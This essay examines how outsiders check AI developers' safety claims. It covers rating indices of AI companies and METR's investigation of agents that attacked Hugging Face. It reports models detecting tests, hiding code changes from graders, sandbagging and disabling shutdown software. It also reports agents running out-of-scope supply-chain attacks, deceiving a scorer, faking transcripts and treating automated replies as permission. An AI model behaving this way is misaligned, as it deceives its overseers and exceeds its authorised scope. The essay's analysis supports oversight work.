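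To accept the safety conclusion, the reader has to assume that the model will behave in ordinary use as it did in the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could get the same score as one that would behave well anyway, and repeating the test wouldn't show which is which.

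Anthropic's public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, describes a test using records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automatic grader. Anthropic asked the model to summarise the work without mentioning the changes, and it disclosed them 96.2% of the time. This result is useful for comparison with other Claude models, but it doesn't establish how often the model would confess to something it had done for a real customer, or whether it would hide the changes in the first place.

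Average scores can also make bad behaviour look rarer than it is. Anthropic notes that another of its tests scores misleading behaviours even in sessions where they are unlikely to come up. If only one session in 50 gives a model a reason to misbehave, and it misbehaves in half of those, its overall rate is 1%. A reader would need the rate for those sessions alone to judge how the model behaves under pressure.

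The same problem can affect capability tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that o3 sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests when this helped it reach a goal Apollo had given it. Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue the goal, so this doesn't show that o3 held back on OpenAI's biology questions. But it means that inferring low ability from a low score also requires assuming that the model was trying.

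### Secrecy and expert judgement

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full set of questions about weaponising a pathogen could help someone do it, and a description of how testers defeated a model's safeguards could help others repeat the attack. Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because later models may learn the answers in training. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as sensitive. For nuclear risks, Anthropic itself receives only high-level results and guidance from the US nuclear security agency, which tests its models.

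But much of the missing information isn't dangerous. Nobody could build a weapon from the number of attempts a model had, the average score of human experts or the highest possible score in a planning experiment. Ho and Berg accept that secrecy explains some omissions but think it is unlikely to explain them all. Elicitation methods are a harder case because they can be commercially valuable as well as useful to attackers.

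McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise for details that are dangerous to publish, in which the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about them in the report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses similar measures, including redaction, restricted reports and yes-or-no confirmations. Anthropic shared its complete weapons assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outside partners. A statement from one of those partners that the thresholds were sensible would have given readers more evidence than Anthropic's assurance that it had shared the assessment.

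Vishwarupe and colleagues would go further. They would not accept a research paper's claim that a model is below a danger threshold if even a confidential reviewer couldn't examine the evidence. Developers would not have to publish hazardous material, but without that review they could make only a weaker claim, such as "our tests gave us no reason for concern".

A developer might also say that no fixed score can determine whether a model is safe, so experts have to weigh all the evidence. This is reasonable, because the science is young and a rigid threshold can be badly wrong. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic published a test result of 69.7%, which fell between the scores that would rule out danger (below 50%) and those that would indicate it (above 80%), so somebody had to interpret it alongside the other results. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its outside experts emphasised the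 model's critical errors while others noticed marked improvements.

A developer that relies on judgement can still explain it. Reed and colleagues suggest that, before testing, developers publish an indicative set of results that would make them rate the risk higher. They could still revise the set if they gave reasons. This would take little extra work, since OpenAI already uses indicative thresholds internally. If a developer can't name any plausible result that would have worried it, readers have little reason to trust its judgement.

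### An unsupported conclusion may still be true

Meta provides the clearest case. It tested its models' hacking ability, got low scores and concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. When other researchers reran the tests and let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's argument was wrong, but Stein-Perlman, who uses the case as an example of terrible elicitation, believes that the model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities.

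A test can be nearly useless even when the model that passes it is probably harmless. Suppose harmless models always pass, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If good elicitation lets the testers catch 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. If poor elicitation lets them catch only 20%, a pass lowers it to about 17%.

Stein-Perlman sometimes went beyond showing that a conclusion lacked support. For example, he wrote that OpenAI's results seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous biological abilities. Ho and Berg were more cautious. They thought the published tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, partly because the tests left out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. But they also thought nobody could rule this out, and that Anthropic was therefore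 largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4. On this view, OpenAI's error with o3 would be claiming more certainty than its tests allowed.

Showing that the reported tests don't support a safety conclusion can be enough to justify precautions, because a framework may require safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out the danger. To show that the conclusion is false, someone usually has to test the model. Meta's critics could do this because they could run both the models and the tests, and SecureBio could measure o3's improvement because it owned the virology questions. Someone who has only the Opus 4 system card can't test the model on Anthropic's 33 private questions.

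## How rating groups turn documents into grades

Few legislators, customers or reporters have time to work out what a virology score means without a human baseline. Rating groups instead give them a letter or percentage grade for each company. Raters have to decide which practices to grade, how much weight to give each one and how to treat a company that has published nothing. Raters who make these decisions differently can give the same company different grades, even when they have read the same documents.

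### From evidence to grade

The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies for its July 2026 index mainly from a public leaderboard of model performance, and made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. It sorted its 37 indicators into six domains. Risk assessment, for example, has six indicators, including dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation and outside testing before release. Current harms has nine, ranging from scores on public safety benchmarks to military use.

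The institute's staff compiled evidence on each company from system cards, frameworks, research papers and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey of about 35 questions, nearly half of them on whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

Each of the seven outside reviewers then graded only the domains that matched their expertise. Their grading sheets describe roughly what each letter means. In governance, an A requires clear, enforceable accountability at all levels, and an F means the company has no credible system. But the institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might give the most weight to outside testing, where OpenAI did well, and another to controlled trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, which no company ran for the flagship models in the index.

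Finally, the institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains equally:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
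| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### Recalculating Anthropic's grade

The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a D+ 1.3 and an F nothing. Anthropic's six letters, in the order of the table, give:

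(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The reported score is 2.66, which is higher than the average calculated from the letter grades. Each letter covers a range of scores, and the institute seems to have averaged the exact domain scores before converting them to letters. It also seems to round down, since Anthropic got a C+ even though 2.66 is much closer to a B-. If so, a domain with a B- could have any score from 2.7 to just under 3.0, and the calculation from the letters gives the lowest possible average. The highest would be just under 2.9. The same calculation comes out too low for all nine companies, which fits this explanation.

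Rounding down makes some tiny differences look important. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute's tables give OpenAI a C, but its text gives a C+. The C is probably correct, since it follows the same rounding as the other grades. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so only the tables show a drop.

The existential safety domain has a larger effect. It covers companies' plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, and their research on the problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this subject, and someone choosing a supplier for today's products might leave it out. Without it, Anthropic's letter grades average 2.80 (14.0 ÷ 5). A more accurate calculation, which starts from the reported score of 2.66, gives between 2.85 and 2.93, depending on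 where in the D+ range Anthropic's existential safety score fell. Anthropic would rise to a B- under either calculation, OpenAI would rise to a C+, and Google DeepMind would keep its C. The institute's finding that no company scored above a C+ therefore depends on including this domain.

Almost any weighting of the domains would produce the same top four companies in the same order. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic only in risk assessment, where both get the same letter. Readers who trust the reviewers' judgements within each domain can therefore rely on the order of these four more than on their overall grades.

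### The reviewers' confidential grades

Those judgements are hard to examine because the institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, although it publishes the evidence it gave them and quotes some of their comments. If two reviewers graded a company, a C could mean that both gave it a C or that one gave it an A and the other an F. Different reviewers also graded different domains, so a domain's grades could be low partly because its reviewers were stricter.

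Reviewers disagreed somewhat in their comments about how to treat missing evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

Confidentiality probably makes the reviewers more candid. An academic who depends on a company for funding or access to its models can give it a D without the company finding out. But the institute could publish the range of grades for each domain without naming the reviewers, which would preserve much of this protection and show readers where they disagreed.

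### Credit for answering the survey

The institute has a reasonable case for giving companies credit for answering its own survey, because it publishes the answers in full and they fill gaps in the public record. The survey is one of ten indicators in the information sharing domain.

If the ten indicators counted equally, full credit on the survey rather than none would add 4.0 ÷ 10 = 0.4 points in that domain and 0.4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07 overall. That is small, but it is more than the 0.01 points by which Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Reviewers chose their own weights, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

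The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. The main reason is probably that companies that work harder on safety are also more willing to describe it. But the survey also supplied evidence for other indicators. Meta, for instance, used it to describe a whistleblower policy that it publishes only in summary. A company that ignored the survey would get no credit for an equally good unpublished policy.

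### The institute as a campaigner

Companies get credit for endorsing the October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The grades suggest reviewers gave this indicator little weight. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, but his company got a D for information sharing. Nobody in Anthropic's leadership signed it, and Anthropic got a B+, its best grade in any domain.

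The Future of Life Institute also grades companies on their broader political positions. On its scale, messages that discourage stronger oversight indicate a D, and messages that actively undermine safety regulation indicate an F. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53. A reader who thought SB 53 was badly designed would not want a safety grade to penalise opposition to it. The institute concludes the index by reporting the panel's view that companies must treat their promises to pause as binding whatever their competitors do. Many people who want safe AI would dispute this policy demand.

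The choice of reviewers probably matters more than any single indicator. The Future of Life Institute selected them and says it looked for experts without conflicts of interest. Most are professors with relevant expertise. But one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework four months before the grading. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published beside the grades.

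People with strong opinions can grade fairly, and these two may be right. A panel that was too hard on the whole industry would lower every company's grade but leave the ranking much the same. Still, sceptics would find the low grades more convincing if the panel included someone who had publicly defended the companies' current approach.

### Scoring only the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) has a much narrower scope, scoring only what twelve companies had written in their safety frameworks. All six authors worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They derived their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well and 100% on one where it meets the highest possible standard.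 Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

This design is more open than the institute's. Each criterion has a fixed, published weight, and the researchers give a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. A company that objects to its result can point to the exact judgement it thinks is wrong.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati technology company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice from any framework on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors, but even the best existing promises fall well short of the standard. The researchers deliberately chose a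 standard they call aspirational.

SaferAI gave Anthropic's safety framework 34%, which would be a clear fail in most exams, while the Future of Life Institute gave it a B- using indicators that SaferAI had developed. The institute reviewed a later version of the framework, which explains some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the choice of scale. A percentage from one rater therefore can't be compared directly with a letter grade from another.

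Fixed weights don't remove the need for judgement either. On a criterion of average weight, raising a score from 50% to 75% adds 25 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.4 percentage points to the total. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is less than one point, so two or three such decisions could reverse their order. One researcher made the first assessment for three of the four parts of the study, another made it for the fourth, and two more then reviewed the scores. Reviewers who see an existing score may hesitate to change it, so their review is a weaker check than independent scoring.

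The main limitation is that Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework contains a promise, but not whether the promise is good or whether the company keeps it. A company could set its danger threshold far too high and still score well for having one. xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, which did not affect its score.

SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. The framework came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. A framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally include many of the things SaferAI looks for. The advice may well have improved the framework, but the high score is weaker evidence of that than the same score from an unconnected rater would be.

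### Stanford's index and its falling average

A third rating, led by researchers at Stanford, measures how much information companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Some indicators concern safety, such as whether a company evaluates risks before release and publishes the results when it releases the model. Many others have little to do with severe risks, such as whether the company discloses how much water it used in training.

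Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their initial scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average. Part of a company's score therefore reflects how much effort it put into dealing with the researchers. IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

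Wan and colleagues report that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 and conclude that earlier progress had deteriorated, though they had largely replaced the test between the two years. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones, and nine stayed the same. The exact 2025 average is 40.69, which the summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds to 41.

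Several indicators became stricter in 2025. Previously, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do. Now it had to list the abilities it had specifically tried to improve in the later stages of training. To get credit for tests that outsiders could reproduce, it had to publish the code and prompts. A few indicators became easier to meet. For example, a company had to disclose only the five largest sources of one kind of training data.

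The set of companies also changed. The four new ones, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine averaged (13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49, so leaving out the new companies removes about half of the apparent fall. This comparison is still imperfect because the 2024 average included five companies that the researchers didn't score in 2025.

Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM. But the two averages can't show how much less companies disclosed, because the researchers changed both the questions and the set of companies they scored. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would give a much better estimate.

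The researchers had to compile the reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. They used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude to search alongside them. For each company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on about 13 indicators, and missed information that people had found on about eight. The researchers checked everything it found, because some of it only looked relevant. Klyman took a job at Google, which the study also scored, in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. A colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

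### How far the ratings agree

Only five companies appear in all three ratings:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Stelling and colleagues, framework score | Wan and colleagues, order among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | 1st |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | 3rd |
| Google or Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 2nd |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | 4th |
| xAI | F | 16% | 5th |

All three rank Anthropic first and xAI last. They disagree about the companies in between, mostly because they measure different things. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study because its framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's former scorecard, covered much more than frameworks and gave Google DeepMind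 20% and Meta only 5%.

Google's lead over OpenAI in the Stanford index comes largely from indicators unrelated to safety tests, such as those on how companies acquire training data. On the five risk indicators, OpenAI earned 60% of the points and Google 20%, which fits better with the other two ratings. Those indicators are therefore more useful than the total for someone interested in severe risks.

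The three raters' agreement about Anthropic and xAI is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain, though the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. It also used Stein-Perlman's list of companies' safety research. All three raters can give credit only for what they can find, so a company that publishes a lot has an advantage in each rating. Anthropic may be the most careful of the five companies, but it would also do well if it were only the best at documenting its work.

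Of the three, only the institute's index is meant to assess conduct, and its overall grade combines conduct with disclosure, promises, research and political positions. Two companies with the same overall grade could therefore have different problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, for example, but reviewers worried that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of its executives. The domain letters and comments are much more useful than the overall grade to anyone who wants to know what a company should change.

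### Claims that raters take on trust

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims and must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. This affects some domains more than others. The current harms domain relies partly on benchmarks run by outsiders and on public evidence such as lawsuits. Reviewers criticised xAI in this domain without needing its own account, citing reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of people, including minors.

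Grades for risk assessment depend much more on what the companies say. The institute credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in the company's tests of whether models can carry out AI research. A year earlier, Stein-Perlman had pointed out that METR's score for an older Claude model on such a test was more than twice Anthropic's. Anthropic may have improved its methods since then. But the reviewers graded written evidence and did not rerun the tests, so they could not easily tell a strong test from a weak one that Anthropic had described well.

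Some evidence of conduct also comes directly from the companies. One indicator records whether they have kept the promises they made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Anthropic's entry lists most of its framework as fully implemented and operational, based on the company's own survey answer.

Raters can also be too harsh on secretive companies, and the institute admits it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Stelling and colleagues defend low scores for undocumented practices by arguing that companies should make such commitments publicly. That is a good reason to mark a company down for accountability, but it doesn't show that the company's models are dangerous.

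Raters could rely less on trust if other outsiders had already checked the companies' tests, but the institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Some companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay some of their outside testers, and others disclose little about whether their testers may publish what they find.

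## What readers cannot check without models or raw results

Raters have to trust companies' claims because the published documents give them little evidence to check those claims against. Outsiders with more access can check more, but most informal auditors have only the documents, though some also test the public product as customers. A few external evaluators get the model before release or with its safeguards switched off. Even fewer see internal records, such as transcripts of what a model did during a test.

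Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model scored 40% on a hacking test. A sceptical reader might ask whether the developer ran the test, whether 40% is the right figure, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability, and whether the developer left out a worse result. How many of these doubts an outsider can resolve depends on access:

| Access | Did the test take place? | Is the score accurate? | Was elicitation adequate? | Did the developer omit bad results? |
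|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Unknown, unless an outside tester confirms it | Only obvious inconsistencies show up | Sometimes doubtful from the published settings | Only gaps against promises or earlier cards show up |
| Public product | Unknown | Partly checkable, if the test is public and the model hasn't changed | A much higher score suggests it wasn't; a similar score proves little | Testers may find bad behaviour, but not whether the developer knew |
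| Model before release or without safeguards | Unknown | Checkable, if the evaluator can rerun the test | Checkable with enough time and computing power | Testers may find more, but still not what the developer knew |
| Internal records | Checkable | Checkable, including whether the model cheated | Settings and failed runs are visible | Checkable only if the records are complete |

An outsider can have one kind of access without the others. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, investigators obtained more than a thousand transcripts but could not query the main model involved.

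### Testing the public product

Some important faults show up in ordinary use. For example, Fangcun needed no permission to find that a DeepSeek model often disabled shutdown software. But a public product usually has filters, which prevent testers from finding out what the model could do if someone stole it or bypassed the filters.

The filters can also obstruct people investigating an attack. Hugging Face had this problem when it tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack on its own systems, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). It used GLM 5.2 instead, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. METR had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI gave it an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR calls crucial for its work. Ordinary customers can't get that version, so when the model refuses a hacking request, they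 learn that the safeguards stopped the request but not whether the model could have carried it out.

Sometimes a developer documents a model without releasing it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to "a limited group of critical industry partners", because it was unusually good at hacking and the partners needed time to prepare. This precaution was sensible, but it prevented the public from testing the card's claims.

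The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about a week. *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate* (2026), a news report on the evaluation, describes the results as "some independent public verification" of Anthropic's account. AISI found that the model was not much better than other recent models at individual hacking tasks, but was better at combining them into a long attack. This supported Anthropic's warning and clarified where the model had improved. But the evaluation covered only hacking, so readers couldn't use it to check Anthropic's claims on other subjects.

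Public testers can check even less when a company uses a model only internally. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. (An agent here is one running copy of a model, working on a task with software tools.) METR calls this model HPIM, short for OpenAI's description, "highly-persistent internal model". The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public. Testing every OpenAI product would therefore have missed the model behind most of the attack.

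### Testing before release and without safeguards

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, allows an unusually direct comparison between a developer's account and an evaluator's result. In the system card, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, more respectful of security boundaries and better at keeping to its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

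AISI had tested Astra in a simulation before its release, with the filters that block hacking switched off, and it published the results on 28 September. In some runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of its task 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

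Both findings can be true. OpenAI's simulation covered coding work, while AISI used information from earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of misbehaviour. A model can behave better in most of its work and worse on hacking tasks. Completing an attack also takes skill, so some of the increase may have come from Astra's greater ability rather than a greater willingness to attack.

Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra could look better or worse than Sol at respecting boundaries, depending on which part of this behaviour one measures.

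Even so, a customer who read OpenAI's claim about authorised scope would hardly expect Astra to complete such attacks more than four times as often as Sol. The customer could not have learned this from the card alone, and testing the product would have meant getting past safeguards designed to block the behaviour. AISI ran its tests with those safeguards partly off, so its figures don't estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. AISI also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

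Different evaluators can also get different results from the same model. The security firm Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had hardened the network with a security company's help and had planted no route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

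The evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways Zero Energy was easier than a real network. It had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI itself disclosed the router fault, which readers could not have found from the success rate alone.

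Time may be another reason for the different results. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. In a separate study, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. To interpret a failed test, a reader therefore needs to know when the testers stopped, and someone with access to the model can check whether it would have succeeded with more time.

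But giving evaluators a model without safeguards is risky. AISI tests some models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking evaluation. The team found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Developers therefore have a good reason to be selective about who gets such access, though they could use the same argument to turn away critics.

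### Transcripts and other internal records

Even an honestly reported score can be wrong if the model cheated. In July AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Evaluators can usually discover such cheating only by reading transcripts or having another model read them.

Scores on ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, could be misleading. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular security flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, a model that doesn't cheat can score at most 65%, and a score of 50% would mean it had solved about 77% of the possible tasks.

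Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They had been told that they would fail if they used another method, but METR believes OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. The agents thought it did, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer instead of just submitting the flags. A high score from such a run might have reflected hacking, cheating or both, and a reader who saw it in a system card could not have known which.

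METR's investigation is the best-documented case of outsiders getting internal records after an incident. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credit for running its models, but METR took no payment.

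They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In July, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. This difference matters for preventing another attack, because better protection for the solutions would have done little to discourage agents that could already produce the flags and were worried about the scorer.

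METR could also check whether it was missing evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out this set's limitations, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript each one came from. It estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because many transcripts had gaps, it had records of slightly more than 90% of that activity.

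Someone who has only a system card can't check for omitted test results by sampling, because that requires a list of all the tests the developer ran, including the ones it didn't report. Such a list would be much less sensitive than the transcripts, and an external evaluator could use it to request a random selection.

Even complete transcripts would not be entirely reliable. Some agents found a way to make a transcript show false output from a command, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These examples were all small experiments, but METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

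The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the agent's point of view. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

### The limits on METR's investigation

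METR agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement covered the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The investigators also couldn't consider whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

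OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used HPIM. METR added a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. The cuts readers can't see therefore probably didn't change the findings, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on this.

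METR couldn't run HPIM, so it couldn't repeat the test under different conditions to see what had caused the behaviour. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a reasonable security measure, but it prevented one of the most informative kinds of test.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It is 37 pages long, compared with 91 for METR's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It covers events before and after the period METR examined, but METR didn't see it before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. The parts of its account that METR didn't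 examine therefore got some outside checking, but OpenAI engaged the advisers itself, and readers have mainly its word for what they concluded.

### What employees told reporters

A month later, reporters published evidence on one of the subjects that METR's agreement excluded. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries the newspaper's report, says the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

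Careful readers already knew part of this from OpenAI's admission about internal monitoring in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. The newspaper added that executives had received a specific warning and had put the release schedule first. No one could have learned this from a system card, and it changes how one judges the company, because a weakness that executives knew about and left alone suggests a problem with who makes the decisions rather than with testing.

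Independent security researchers also told the newspaper that they had found flaws that could let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. They said other flaws would have let them see the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. A spokesperson replied that the company had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised, took safety concerns seriously, and had internal channels for reporting them.

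The two employees spoke anonymously and may not know about every precaution the company took, and the public can't read the emails in full. Their account is still stronger than an anonymous complaint alone, because the reporters saw the emails. But this kind of evidence depends on somebody being willing to leak, so a company with no leaks may be safe, or its employees may be loyal or frightened. Reporters can't check companies systematically this way, as an auditor with a right to inspect records could.

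### Permission to publish

Informal auditors have one advantage over people with better access, which is that they can publish a fault in a system card the same day they find it, without asking the developer. METR had to negotiate its questions, its quotations and some of its wording. OpenAI also commented on the draft beyond its redactions, and METR changed the emphasis and tone as well as making corrections.

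METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if no one pays for the report, though this doesn't mean that METR hid anything important.

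Some readers thought this disqualified the report. OpenAI called METR's work an "independent investigation" in its summary. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, replied that no other industry would call it independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. The commenter praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI's terms. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the evidence, and said the result was much better than having only the company's own account.

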